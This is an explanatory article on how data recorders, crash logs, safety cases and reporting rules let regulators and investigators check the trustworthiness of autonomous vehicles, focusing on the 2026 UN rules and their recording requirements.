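# Logs, explanations and other trust indicators in autonomous vehicles for regulatory inspection

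## Why trust in a self-driving vehicle needs evidence that outsiders can check

Trust indicators in autonomous vehicles are features and records that let people outside the manufacturer check whether a vehicle, or the company that built it, deserves trust. The main kinds are protected data logs, explanations of what the vehicle did, displays of its status, and reports that the manufacturer files with authorities. They matter because people can learn very little about a self-driving vehicle by watching it or even riding in it. Its behaviour depends on software that changes with updates, and the worst mistakes are rare enough that a passenger could take a hundred uneventful rides and learn almost nothing about them.

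Human drivers pose a similar problem, and society has long accepted limited testing of them. In *Challenges for trustworthy autonomous vehicles*, Hoppe, Hagemann and colleagues ask why people accept that a learner gets a licence after very few lessons (nine hours in their German example) yet distrust a machine with years of engineering behind it. Part of the answer is presumably that a driving examiner knows roughly how people see and react, and so can leave a great deal untested. An examiner can't rely on that knowledge to test software, which reaches decisions in a fundamentally different way from humans, according to the International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025). The report adds that countries' existing rules, which treat drivers and vehicles separately, do not suit a vehicle that is its own driver.

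In June 2026 the UN forum that writes international vehicle standards adopted the first global rules meant to fill that gap. Among other things, the rules require manufacturers to fit a data recorder and to keep reporting on how their vehicles perform after deployment (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

### Driver assistance and automated driving

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task, on a sustained basis, within set conditions. The term comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body that grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) counts only Levels 3 to 5 as an ADS. The lower levels are driver assistance.

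At Level 2, the car can steer, accelerate and brake, but a person must watch the road constantly. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" is a Level 2 system despite its name, according to FleetPoint's *BMW and Mercedes are pausing eyes-off Level 3 autonomy*. At Level 3, the person may look away while the system drives, but must stay available and take over when asked. At Level 4, nobody needs to take over as long as the vehicle stays within its set conditions. Alphabet's Waymo runs the best-known Level 4 service. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that Waymo had opened driverless rides in 14 cities by September 2026.

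Current examples of Level 3 are harder to find. Mercedes-Benz and BMW both sold Level 3 systems and then dropped them; electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) attributes this to expensive technology that drivers could use in only a few situations. Level 3 activity has moved to China, which gave its first conditional approvals to Level 3 cars in December 2025 and has a second batch under way, according to Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026). Volkswagen began Level 3 road tests in Hefei in October 2026 and has a target of 2027 for having the technology ready, according to People's Daily Online's *Volkswagen begins Level 3 autonomous driving road tests in east China* (2026).

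A self-driving system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which its maker built it to work, including roads, speeds, weather, lighting and places. BMW's discontinued system had a narrow ODD. According to heise's *Autonomous Driving*, it drove only on motorways with physically separated lanes and only up to 60 km/h. Waymo's public service also has limits. When the company opened it to everyone in Dallas in August 2026, it had not started driverless testing on the city's freeways.

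The levels differ in who must watch the road, not in how capable the car is. BMW's newer Level 2 assistant, which S&P Global Mobility (2026) describes, allows hands-off motorway driving at up to 130 km/h, more than twice the top speed of the Level 3 system that BMW withdrew. Two cars could pass a police officer at the same speed, both with the driver's hands in the lap, and in one the driver would be neglecting a duty while in the other the software would be driving as its maker intended. An outside observer could not tell these cases apart, which is why the recorder in the UN rules has to log who or what was driving.

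### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the vehicle and the company behind it, regardless of what anyone feels. Hoppe and colleagues trace the two ideas to separate research traditions. In the social sciences, trust rests on a person's own judgement of a vehicle's abilities, benevolence and integrity. Engineers treat trustworthiness as a set of technical properties, which they prefer to define in measurable terms. The German electrical engineering association VDE lists ten, including reliability, safety, security, explainability and ethics. The International Transport Forum adopts a standard definition that is more useful to a regulator: the ability to meet expectations in a "demonstrable, verifiable and measurable way".

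Sources define trust and trustworthiness differently. *TrustFSDV* (Kuru, 2022) defines trust as a perception of what the vehicle can do and trustworthiness as a perception of how well it operates. Treating both as perceptions makes it awkward to describe the case regulators worry about most, in which everyone wrongly perceives a vehicle as sound. The security engineer Ross Anderson, whom Hoppe and colleagues cite, distinguished the two more sharply. He defined a trusted system as one whose failure can do damage and a trustworthy system as one that will not fail.

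People can trust a self-driving vehicle too little or too much for its actual reliability. Hoppe and colleagues cite an American Automobile Association survey in which 85% of 1,107 Americans were afraid or unsure of self-driving technology, a share that had held steady for several years. They also describe overtrust, as when a driver leaves everything to an assistance system and picks up a phone, sometimes with fatal results. A campaign that simply raised trust would reduce the fear but worsen the overtrust. The better aim is trust calibration, meaning that a person's trust matches the system's real reliability, and researchers have tested whether displays and explanations help passengers achieve it. Calibrating trust also requires evidence about the vehicle itself.

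### What makes an indicator robust

A trust indicator is robust if it is hard to fake, someone independent of the maker can check it, and it remains informative when the maker has reason to hide a fault. To meet the first condition, an indicator must be harder for a careless company to produce than for a careful one. An expensive film about safety costs both companies the same, so a viewer cannot use it to tell them apart. The third condition is needed in addition to the second because an auditor can verify every document in a folder and still be misled if the company chose which documents went in.

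Advertisements do not give outsiders evidence they can check. For years Chinese carmakers competed with labels such as "L2.5" and "L2.9", which do not exist in SAE's scale, and with tallies of the cities their systems covered. Gasgoo's *Mandatory NOA Standards Loom* (2026) observes that carmakers relied on people believing these claims and did not have to verify them, and that a mandatory national standard is now ending the practice. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) invites Dallas residents to experience "the safety, reliability, and magic of Waymo". The safety claim may well be true, but a company with a poor record could print the same sentence, so readers cannot use it to judge whether the vehicles are safe.

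A published crash rate is better evidence, but how much better depends on who counts the crashes and what they divide by. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses data from the state's utilities commission to report that Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026 and that nearly half of the miles were driven without a passenger. These figures don't include crashes, but they show how much a crash rate can depend on which miles are counted. A hypothetical fleet with ten crashes in five million miles, half of those miles without a passenger, could correctly report either two crashes per million miles driven or four per million miles with a passenger aboard.

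Comparing self-driving vehicles with human drivers is also difficult, because people drive in the snow and on the back roads that a vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) may exclude. The International Transport Forum warns that simple comparisons cause difficulties for certification. It asks for like-for-like comparisons that also consider whether risk has moved from one group of people to another. Deaths are also rare, which makes their rate hard to estimate. If a fleet drives N miles without a death, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/N at 95% confidence, so even 100 million miles without a death cannot rule out a rate of three deaths per 100 million miles.

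A crash rate published on a company's own website is weak evidence. It takes some effort to fake, but outsiders can check only what the company releases. The rate is much stronger evidence when the law requires every operator to report crashes and mileage on the same terms. Even then, it describes a whole fleet, so an investigator can't use it to find out why a particular car hit a cyclist.

For that question, a sealed log comes closest to being robust evidence. The car writes it before anyone knows whether the entries will help or hurt the maker, and a good seal makes later alteration difficult or at least detectable. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's account of the draft UN rules, says that the recorder must resist unauthorised access and manipulation, and that investigators must be able to retrieve the data through an electronic interface in standard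 formats. It adds that manufacturers supply the information needed to interpret the data. Anyone reading the log therefore still depends partly on the company under examination. A seal also protects only what the system wrote, so if the software mistook a pedestrian for a shadow, the log will contain that error.

### Who needs evidence, and for what

People come to the vehicle with different questions and very different amounts of time.

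| Who | Main question | Time to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Is the system driving, and do I need to do anything? | Seconds |
| Buyer | Does it do what the seller promises, and how safely? | Days or weeks |
| Police officer | Who or what was driving just now? | Minutes, at the roadside |
| Crash investigator | What did the system detect and do before impact, and could other vehicles do the same? | Months |
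| Approval authority | Is the system safe enough to allow on the road, and does it stay so? | Months before sale, years after |
| Insurer | Who pays for this crash, and what should cover cost? | Weeks or months |
| Court | Did someone breach a duty, and does the proof survive attack by the other side? | Often years |

An indicator that helps one party can be useless to another. A dashboard light shows the passenger that the system is active, but unless the car also records this, the court has only the passenger's memory to rely on. A fleet-wide crash rate may help the buyer and the authority, but it doesn't help the officer at the roadside.

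Kuru writes that the law broadly treats the automated system as the operator while it is engaged, which makes the company responsible for a crash even when people are on board. National laws vary more than this suggests, and Kuru also notes that how to split liability among the many suppliers of a vehicle's parts is an open question. Where the rule holds, the time at which the system switched off can decide whether the driver or the manufacturer pays. The manufacturer then has a direct financial interest in what the record shows, and it also designed the device that makes the record.

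### Approval before sale, and evidence after it

Countries check vehicles in two main ways. Under type approval, which the European Union uses, an authority tests and approves a vehicle type before the maker may sell it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out the details for fully automated vehicles. The European Commission has since widened the regulation's scope and brought its definitions closer to the UN's. Under self-certification, which the United States uses, the maker declares that its vehicle meets the federal safety standards and puts it on sale. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), steps in later if it finds a defect.

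Self-certification works tolerably well when the standard is a precise test. According to Sidley, federal law requires American standards to be specific and objective. That suits brakes and headlamps because a laboratory can measure their performance, but there is no such test yet for driving through traffic. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) found no federal safety rule for automated driving systems (ADS) in force in May 2026. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* describes a research project on how 81 existing standards apply to novel designs, particularly vehicles with an ADS. An American company can therefore truthfully certify that its robotaxi meets every applicable standard without having shown a federal official how well it drives.

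The authority has to use crash reports, recorded data and investigations to learn what it did not learn before a vehicle was sold. The United States therefore relies heavily on incident reporting, which covers both ADS and Level 2 systems. In 2026 NHTSA asked to renew the reporting scheme for three years, with less paperwork and more focus on safety-critical information. If the reports are incomplete, regulators have no earlier examination of the vehicle's driving to rely on.

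The UN rules come in two versions to fit both systems. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185, under a 1958 agreement, is for type-approval countries such as the EU members and Japan, which recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26, under a 1998 agreement, also covers the United States, China and Canada, but it isn't directly binding, and each country decides how much of it to adopt into its own law. A country that cannot adopt it notifies the forum in writing and gives the reason, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

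Regulation No. 185 is not yet law either. UN News expected it to enter into force within about a month of the vote, but a treaty notice of 30 July gave the member countries six months to object (United Nations, 2026). The regulation will be rejected only if more than a fifth of them object, so its status will remain uncertain until the end of January 2027.

Both versions rest on a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The maker states a claim, supports it with test results, simulations and road data, and argues that this evidence is sufficient. The main claim is that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk; Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* describes the standard as a "competent and careful human driver". Narrower claims support it, for instance that the vehicle yields to pedestrians at unlit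 crossings. A reviewer can challenge any of these claims, for example by asking whether the simulated pedestrians behaved like real ones. Sidley points out that the draft sets no numerical performance thresholds, so the assessment depends heavily on the reviewer's skill and on evidence that the maker selected. Authorities may demand demonstrations or further tests. The maker must also monitor its vehicles in use, investigate and report safety-relevant occurrences, and update its list of hazards. A series of near misses at unlit crossings can therefore invalidate a claim that seemed sound at approval.

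## What the recorder saves, and when

Several years before any regulation required it, researchers and crash investigators wanted a record of what automated systems do. Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry a recorder like an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and relevant data on the machine's internal status. They argued that investigators would need this record to discover how and why a robot had caused an accident. This is a good argument because behaviour alone often doesn't reveal the cause. A car that swerves may have detected an obstacle that wasn't there or planned a bad path around a real one, and only internal data can show which happened. Winfield and Jirotka also thought the public was unlikely to trust autonomous systems without this transparency, which is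 less certain because few passengers will ever see a recorder's contents.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents in the United States, reached a similar view after a crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. A Tesla with its Autopilot driver assistance switched on drove into the side of a lorry crossing the road, killing the Tesla's driver. In its 2017 report on the crash, the board asked the US Department of Transportation to define the data that investigators need to understand automated control systems, including each system's control status and how often, and for how long, it acted. The board also asked NHTSA to use these definitions as a benchmark for new vehicles.

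With continuous recording, nobody has to predict which moments will matter. A defined list is easier to enforce because an authority can check that each item is present, and it also lets investigators compare records from different makes. The UN rules use elements of both approaches. The recorder logs a short list of events throughout every trip and saves dense data only around occurrences that the rules define in advance.

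### Why an ordinary crash recorder is not enough

Many ordinary cars already carry an event data recorder (EDR), which saves a few seconds of vehicle motion and control data around a crash. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021) contains the approval rules for these devices. EDRs work well when two cars collide, but they typically record only if the crash is severe enough to deploy the airbags (Chen and Hynd, 2025, *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*), so a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist may leave no record.

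One of the triggers in Regulation No. 160 is a change in the car's speed of more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. A collision with a pedestrian can fall well short of this threshold because the car is so much heavier than the person. Suppose a car of 1,800 kg hits a pedestrian of 75 kg at 50 km/h and carries the person along. By conservation of momentum, the car's new speed is 50 × 1,800 / 1,875 = 48 km/h. The collision could easily kill the pedestrian, but it slows the car by only 2 km/h, a quarter of the threshold.

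Even when an EDR records, its data leave out most of what matters about an automated vehicle. Braking 1.2 seconds before impact looks much the same in the data whether a person or a computer applied the brakes. Chen and Hynd list what a recorder for automated driving adds: the status and control inputs of the person operating the vehicle, the conditions around the vehicle, and the system's health and faults.

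Regulators are also trying to improve the EDR itself. The *UN R160* page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rule-making, describes a proposed revision that would make EDRs record collisions with vulnerable road users and interventions by advanced safety systems. It is still unclear whether a self-driving vehicle will need both kinds of recorder. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working group on recorders postponed that decision in February 2026 until it had analysed how far the two overlap.

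### The log of the trip

The recorder in the new UN rules is the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). *Regulatory advances in highly automated driving* (Doherty, 2021) quotes the framework text that set its purpose, which is to let investigators "establish the cause of any crash" and identify the status of both the driving system and the driver. Finding out who was driving requires only a handful of entries, but they must cover the whole trip, while finding the cause of a crash requires far more detail about a few seconds.

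The working group first wrote its requirements as guidance, which the World Forum endorsed in June 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving (DSSAD)* (2025). The drafters then moved the guidance into annexes of the two new rules and put general requirements in the main text.

Under GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, the recorder must write a time-stamped entry whenever a driving feature switches on or off, the vehicle leaves its operational design domain (ODD), or the system makes a fallback response. In a fallback response, a system that can't continue normally hands over to a person or brings the vehicle to a safe stop. Chen and Hynd's longer list of entries includes requests for the person to take over, anything the system did to prevent a takeover that it assessed as unsafe, detected collisions, and severe failures of the sensors, the driving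 system or the vehicle.

An invented log from a Level 3 car shows how such entries fit together.

| Time | Entry | What an investigator can infer |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Feature activated | The software starts driving |
| 14:19:31 | ODD exit, heavy rain | Conditions are now outside those the maker designed for |
| 14:19:31 | Takeover request | The person on board should take the wheel |
| 14:19:42 | Fallback begins | Nobody took over in 11 seconds, so the car starts to stop by itself |
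| 14:19:49 | Collision detected | The software was still driving at impact |

The last row is inferred from the absence of a deactivation entry after 14:02:10. If nobody has removed an entry, the software must have been driving when the car crashed. According to Chen and Hynd, a record like this would establish in Great Britain that the manufacturer, or the company authorised to answer for the vehicle's driving, was legally liable and the person on board was not.

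Inspectors cannot determine the cause of the crash from the log's five entries. The car may have braked too gently, or it may have stopped properly and been hit by another driver.

### Triggering events and the seconds around them

To find the cause, investigators use time-series data, which the recorder samples at a fixed rate. When an event such as a collision triggers it, the recorder saves these data in detail, including vehicle dynamics and sensor information. Because the recorder can't anticipate a crash, the vehicle must hold the most recent seconds of data in a buffer that it continually overwrites. After the trigger, the recorder keeps the buffer's contents and continues recording for a set time. A violent crash may cut the power before the recorder has finished, and in February 2026 the working group agreed on language for power and communication failures.

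A collision is the obvious trigger for saving detailed data. Chen and Hynd also count a fallback that the system starts by itself, so the recorder in the invented log could have begun saving at 14:19:42, before anything had gone wrong.

Regulation No. 185 applies to buses and lorries as well as cars, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), and choosing a trigger is harder for these heavy vehicles. Their existing recorders can respond to the vehicle's last stop, the action of a safety system, or sudden deceleration. In May 2026 two industry bodies, OICA for vehicle manufacturers and CLEPA for European suppliers, objected that none of these reliably indicates a crash. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), which summarises their paper, they also consider sudden deceleration too sensitive a trigger if the recorder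 must keep its data for several months. They would rely on a detected collision, alongside either the airbag system or a new independent trigger.

A city bus stops hundreds of times a day, and a recorder that saved a file for every sharp stop would wear out its memory or have to delete old files to make room for new ones. GlobalAutoRegs reports a proposal for ordinary heavy-vehicle event data recorders that could reduce this problem. After one type of trigger, the recorder would hold the data only in temporary memory, and it would write them to permanent memory if another trigger followed or someone turned off the vehicle's master switch.

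### Detected objects and images

The time-series data include a record of detected objects, the road users and obstacles that the software has recognised around the vehicle. Drafters discussed this item for more than a year. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists a January 2025 paper on object data and German comments from that March. In February 2026 the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom jointly proposed wording on detected objects and on the precision of the data, and the working group approved definitions that month.

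The recorder must also save visual images. Drafts from early 2026 left the field for whether images were compulsory blank. In April the working group agreed to fill it with "Mandatory", for the period from 7 seconds before the triggering event to 7 seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The group made the same correction to both rules. Further amendments in May removed the remaining brackets from the recording provisions of Regulation No. 185 and were included in the text for the June vote.

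Images are valuable because an investigator can compare them with the object list. If a car hits a pedestrian without slowing down, and the pedestrian appears in the images but not in the list, the car's perception failed. If the pedestrian appears in both, and in about the right place, the fault lies later, perhaps in how the software predicted the person's movements. Braking data may show that the software commanded a stop but the brakes did not respond. Without images, a perception failure would be very hard to recognise, because the object list would look the same as if no pedestrian had been there.

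Some newer driving systems may not produce a clear object list. In an end-to-end system, a single neural network turns sensor data into driving commands, and it need not label anything as a pedestrian. An investigator may therefore have to rely mostly on the images and the vehicle's own movements, and would have difficulty telling whether the network failed to detect a pedestrian or detected one and responded badly. The European Commission submitted a proposal on recording for end-to-end systems in March 2025.

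Camera images have limits as evidence too. At night a lidar sensor, which measures distance with laser pulses, may detect a person who is nearly invisible in the camera image. An investigator who relied on the image alone might wrongly conclude that the car lacked the information it needed. The images also show bystanders who never agreed to appear in them.

### When the rules take effect

Regulation No. 185 does not bind manufacturers yet. It will enter into force on about 30 January 2027 unless too many member countries object. Even then, according to the United Nations notice, it won't bind countries that have notified their disagreement or their intention not to apply it on that date.

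Global Technical Regulation No. 26 has no comparable date, because each country decides whether to adopt it. Sidley expects that the United States "almost certainly will not" adopt it. American robotaxis, including the largest driverless fleet outside China, could therefore keep operating without a recorder that meets the UN list. Their makers may still choose to follow the list so that they can sell elsewhere.

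### Sampling rates and what they can settle

Whether time-series data can answer a question often depends on the gap between samples. In March 2026 the working group chose 10 samples a second (10 Hz) over 2 for the revised EDR. Regulators wanted the higher rate for reconstructing accidents, while industry objected to the burden of implementing it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In June governments and industry still disagreed about sampling rates, and the group left the figures in square brackets, which mark text that is not final. The dispute concerns the EDR, not the DSSAD, but a given sampling rate leaves the same gap between samples in both.

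A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres a second. With hard braking at 7 m/s², the rate assumed in the table, it stops in about 2 seconds and 14 metres.

| | 2 Hz | 10 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between samples at 50 km/h | 6.9 m | 1.4 m |
| Speed lost between samples in hard braking | 12.6 km/h | 2.5 km/h |
| Samples during the whole stop | about 4 | about 20 |
| Distance a pedestrian walks between samples | 0.7 m | 0.14 m |

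An investigator can tell from a 2 Hz record whether the car was speeding, whether it was slowing down well before impact, and roughly what path it took. That would be enough to resolve many crash investigations, but the rate is too low for questions about reaction time. Suppose the software took one second to brake after a pedestrian stepped off the kerb. Each of those two moments could fall anywhere between two samples, so the record would be consistent with any delay from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. A delay of 0.5 seconds would be quicker than most human drivers could manage, while 1.5 seconds might count as a defect. At 10 Hz the range narrows to between 0.9 and 1.1 seconds.

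The last sample before impact can also overstate the impact speed, by up to 12.6 km/h at 2 Hz if the car was braking hard. For a pedestrian, that difference in speed could mean a serious injury instead of bruises. An investigator can estimate the speed between samples, but only by assuming that the car braked steadily. Even 10 Hz is too slow to capture the impact itself, which lasts roughly a tenth of a second. To study the forces on the vehicle, investigators need the acceleration data that an EDR records at a much higher rate.

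In the 7 seconds before an event, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 97 metres, about seven times the distance it needs for an emergency stop. At 130 km/h it covers 253 metres, well over twice the 93 metres it needs to stop at the same braking rate. The recording is therefore long enough to show almost any sudden hazard from the moment it appeared. Investigators can use the 7 seconds after the event to check whether the car stayed where it was or tried to drive off with someone underneath it.

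A 7-second recording window is too short to capture a slow failure to hand over control. In May 2026 the UK's Department for Transport gave the working group details of a collision that the NTSB had investigated. The car gave the driver a 5-second alert, then an 8-second alert, then a third to put their hands on the wheel. Even if the collision had come at the start of the third alert, a 7-second window would have missed all of the first. Time-stamped log entries fill this gap with little data, since each alert needs only one line. OICA and CLEPA have proposed that EDRs cover the previous 600 seconds for drowsiness warnings and 240 seconds for distraction warnings.

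### Other rules on recording

UN Regulation No. 157, the 2021 rule on automated lane keeping, was the first to require a DSSAD, and Mercedes-Benz and BMW sold their Level 3 systems under it. The DSSAD stores coded entries for events such as activation, takeover requests, emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions and severe failures, with the time to the nearest second. It does not save time-series data, so investigators depend on the EDR for the car's movements. If a car hits a pedestrian too lightly to trigger the EDR, they might have an entry showing that the car detected a collision but no data on its approach. Regulation No. 185 mainly adds the dense data that would fill this gap.

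The European Commission's Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles, including their data recorders, and leaves lane keeping to Regulation No. 157. It is simpler to establish who was driving a fully automated vehicle, because the regulation allows a vehicle with both manual and automated modes to change between them only when stationary. A remote operator may confirm a manoeuvre or request a stop but may not drive. A collision on the move therefore can't happen during a handover, and investigators are more likely to ask what a remote operator approved and what the vehicle then did.

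The EU amended the regulation in March 2026, mainly to allow approval of automated valet parking, as ERTICO's *New EU rules for automated valet parking* explains. A car parking itself at 5 km/h could hit a concrete pillar or run over a child without reaching the EDR's threshold, which is a change in speed of 8 km/h. For this use, the recorder also needs a trigger that responds to contact.

China's mandatory national standard for these recorders, GB 44497-2024, took effect on 1 January 2026, about a year before Regulation No. 185 can. China is also preparing a wider national regulation on automated driving. In January 2026 its representative told UN delegates that the regulation would build on the draft Global Technical Regulation but contain additional and more detailed provisions. A company that sells in both China and Europe may have to design its recorder to meet two overlapping sets of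 requirements.

### How TRL chose a minimum dataset

Automated vehicles process far more data than any recorder could keep, so someone has to decide what is essential. The UK government commissioned TRL, a British transport research company where Chen and Hynd work, to draw up a list for the UN negotiations. TRL started with the data elements available in an automated vehicle that might be useful in a DSSAD. Its collision investigation specialists then sorted these into essential and desirable elements.

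TRL drafted a specification for each priority element, balancing investigators' needs against the recording burden on manufacturers. It checked these specifications against international standards and recommended design practices to confirm that vehicles could supply the data in the proposed form. It then worked out how a regulator would use the time-series data to look for inconsistencies between the system's planned actions, the vehicle's actual movements, and the manufacturer's safety claims.

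The link to safety claims is probably the most useful part of the method. For instance, an approval authority that has accepted a claim about unlit crossings can check whether a vehicle that crashed on one behaved as the maker said it would. An EDR doesn't record enough for that comparison.

TRL justified its choices with worked examples of plausible incidents, each showing why a reconstruction would need certain elements. The examples are a sensible way to persuade negotiators but a weak test of the list, because the people who chose the elements also wrote the incidents. A stronger test would take a sample of real crashes involving automated vehicles and count how many an investigator could explain with the minimum dataset alone. TRL's feasibility filter also favours data that vehicles already produce, so it would tend to leave out any useful signal missing from current designs.

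The UK presented the results to the working group in March 2025 but did not get everything it wanted. In November it was still submitting papers on data elements that the group had not resolved.

### The dispute over near misses

TRL described its task as covering collisions, emergency manoeuvres and near misses. Near misses proved the hardest to put into a rule because they have to be defined first, whereas a collision is a physical event that a sensor can register. There is still a strong case for recording them. A vehicle that misses a cyclist by luck has the same fault as one that hits the cyclist, and an authority that waits for serious crashes learns slowly because they are rare.

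The European Commission proposed that the recorder save detailed data whenever the time to collision fell below some threshold. EU law already has a formula for this. When one vehicle approaches another from behind at constant speed, the time to collision is the distance between them divided by the difference in their speeds. A car at 50 km/h that is 20 metres behind a stationary vehicle has a time to collision of 1.4 seconds. If it is only 10 metres behind a vehicle moving 5 km/h slower, the figure is 7.2 seconds. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the formula divides the car's distance from the pedestrian's line of movement by the car's speed.

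The formula assumes constant speeds and takes account of each road user's path. A car that overtakes a cyclist with 30 centimetres to spare is on a parallel path, so the calculated time to collision never becomes short, even though most cyclists would call it a near miss. The Commission's papers from September and December 2025 also discuss a "Euclidean" time to collision, which presumably uses the straight-line distance between two road users and so would catch the close pass. But it could also catch a lot of ordinary driving. Two cars approaching each other on a two-lane road at 50 km/h each are closing at 27.8 metres a second, so when they are 20 metres apart the straight-line figure is about 0.7 seconds. A one-second trigger would therefore fire for almost every oncoming car.

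OICA and CLEPA submitted a position on the Commission's trigger on 31 October 2025 and proposed their own changes to the draft text five days later. They may have had the same concerns as in the related disputes, where they opposed a higher sampling rate because of the burden and the deceleration trigger for heavy vehicles because it would fire too easily. SAE International sent suggestions on thresholds in late November, and the Commission presented two revised proposals on 2 December. The group still had not agreed on a trigger when the main drafts went forward in January 2026.

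The industry's concern about false alarms is reasonable, as the example of the oncoming cars shows, but the solution should be a better threshold rather than leaving out near misses. Researchers could test candidate thresholds on existing fleet data, counting how often each one is crossed and how often a reviewer agrees that the event was dangerous.

Even with a perfect threshold, if the vehicle calculates the time to collision from its own list of detected objects, the trigger can fire only for those objects. A car that passed within half a metre of a child it had not detected would save nothing, although this is the kind of event an authority most needs to know about. The only evidence might be a pedestrian's complaint or footage from another car's camera.

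The negotiators left near misses to a second phase of work. In March 2026 the working group noted that it still had to clarify the concepts and what recording near misses would contribute to safety. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the second phase is expected to include at least two rounds of amendments to both UN rules, with intermediate drafts due by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029. Until then, the UN rules will require a detailed record of a near miss only if it also sets off another trigger, such as the system beginning a fallback.

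## Keeping the log complete and unaltered

An investigator can rely on a log only if it survives the crash and still matches what the vehicle originally wrote. The impact may destroy the memory or cut the power before the recorder has finished writing. Later entries may overwrite important ones. An outsider, such as an owner who wants to blame the software, may change or erase entries. The maker may do the same, or may have programmed the vehicle to leave out awkward events. If the clock is wrong, even a complete and unaltered log can seem to contradict a witness or another car's recorder.

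The maker is the hardest of these threats to guard against because it writes the software and usually controls the secret keys. Tesla and Cruise, a former robotaxi company, have already had disputes with regulators and courts over crash evidence. Most protective techniques work well against outsiders, but against the maker only if someone else also holds part of the proof.

### Surviving the crash

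The recorder's buffer is usually volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power fails, so after a trigger the recorder copies the data to non-volatile memory, such as a flash chip. A capacitor or small battery can power the recorder long enough to finish the copy, but the log may still lack data from after an impact. For example, a camera that loses power on impact won't produce the images required from the seconds after it.

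UNECE Regulation No. 157, the rule on automated lane keeping, requires the log of a car or van to remain readable after an impact as severe as those in the UN's frontal and side crash tests, which use speeds of 50 or 56 km/h. The log must also remain readable without the main power supply. The regulation allows systems that drive at up to 130 km/h, and a car at that speed has 5.4 times as much kinetic energy as at 56 km/h. A recorder could therefore meet the requirement and still fail in a bad motorway crash, although the car would normally brake before hitting anything. Makers of buses and lorries can instead show that the storage device withstands a mechanical shock test and sits in the cab or another strong part of the vehicle.

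Fire protection is a bigger gap. An aircraft's flight recorder must survive an hour at 1,100 °C. For road vehicles, the UN working group still had not agreed on fire-resistant storage in February, according to UNECE's *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs lists survivability among the proposed topics for the next two steps of the EDR rules, which UNECE's *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA* schedules for March 2027 and November 2028.

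A copy sent off the vehicle would survive a vehicle fire, and UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* allows storage on or off the vehicle. A log entry of about 100 bytes can be sent almost at once, even over a weak mobile connection, but images take longer. If four cameras each produce 5 megabits a second, the 14 seconds around an event come to 35 megabytes, which would take 28 seconds to send at 10 megabits a second. The car would have to keep its power and signal for that long after the crash. If the copy goes to the maker's own server, the maker can still change it.

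### Overwriting

When a recorder's memory is full, Regulation No. 157 requires it to overwrite the oldest entries first. The maker must document how much the recorder can hold. The regulation leaves retention periods to national and regional law, though a footnote equates 2,500 time stamps with six months of use. That is about 14 entries a day, which seems reasonable for a private car. A commercial vehicle that logged 100 a day would fill the same memory in 25 days, so the record of a collision might be overwritten before an injured pedestrian had sought legal advice.

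Someone could also overwrite the log on purpose, and a driver facing prison might consider it worth the effort. Switching the system on and off adds two entries, so 1,250 cycles would replace all 2,500. At ten seconds a cycle, this would take about three and a half hours on a motorway, provided the car still worked.

Recorders usually protect the data from a serious event by locking them so that later events can't overwrite them. Ordinary EDRs do this when the airbags deploy. In April 2026 the industry bodies OICA and CLEPA proposed clearer locking conditions for rollovers and collisions with vulnerable road users, according to GlobalAutoRegs. But if the trigger is too sensitive, locked files from harmless events could leave no room for data from a crash.

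Chen and Hynd expected the new UN rules to make recorders keep relevant data for a defined period. Setting the length of that period was evidently difficult, since GlobalAutoRegs lists UK proposals on data retention from December 2025, only a month before the main drafts went forward.

### Signed entries

Engineers use hash functions to detect alterations. A hash function turns data of any length into a short value. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two different inputs that give the same value. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256-bit values. A recorder can sign an entry by combining its hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the entry came from that recorder and has not changed since it was signed.

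The signing key has to stay secret even from someone who takes the recorder apart, so makers can put it in a secure chip that produces signatures without releasing the key. An owner who edits the memory with a laptop then cannot produce a valid signature. However, the chip signs whatever the vehicle's software passes to it, so a hacker who controls the software can get it to sign false entries.

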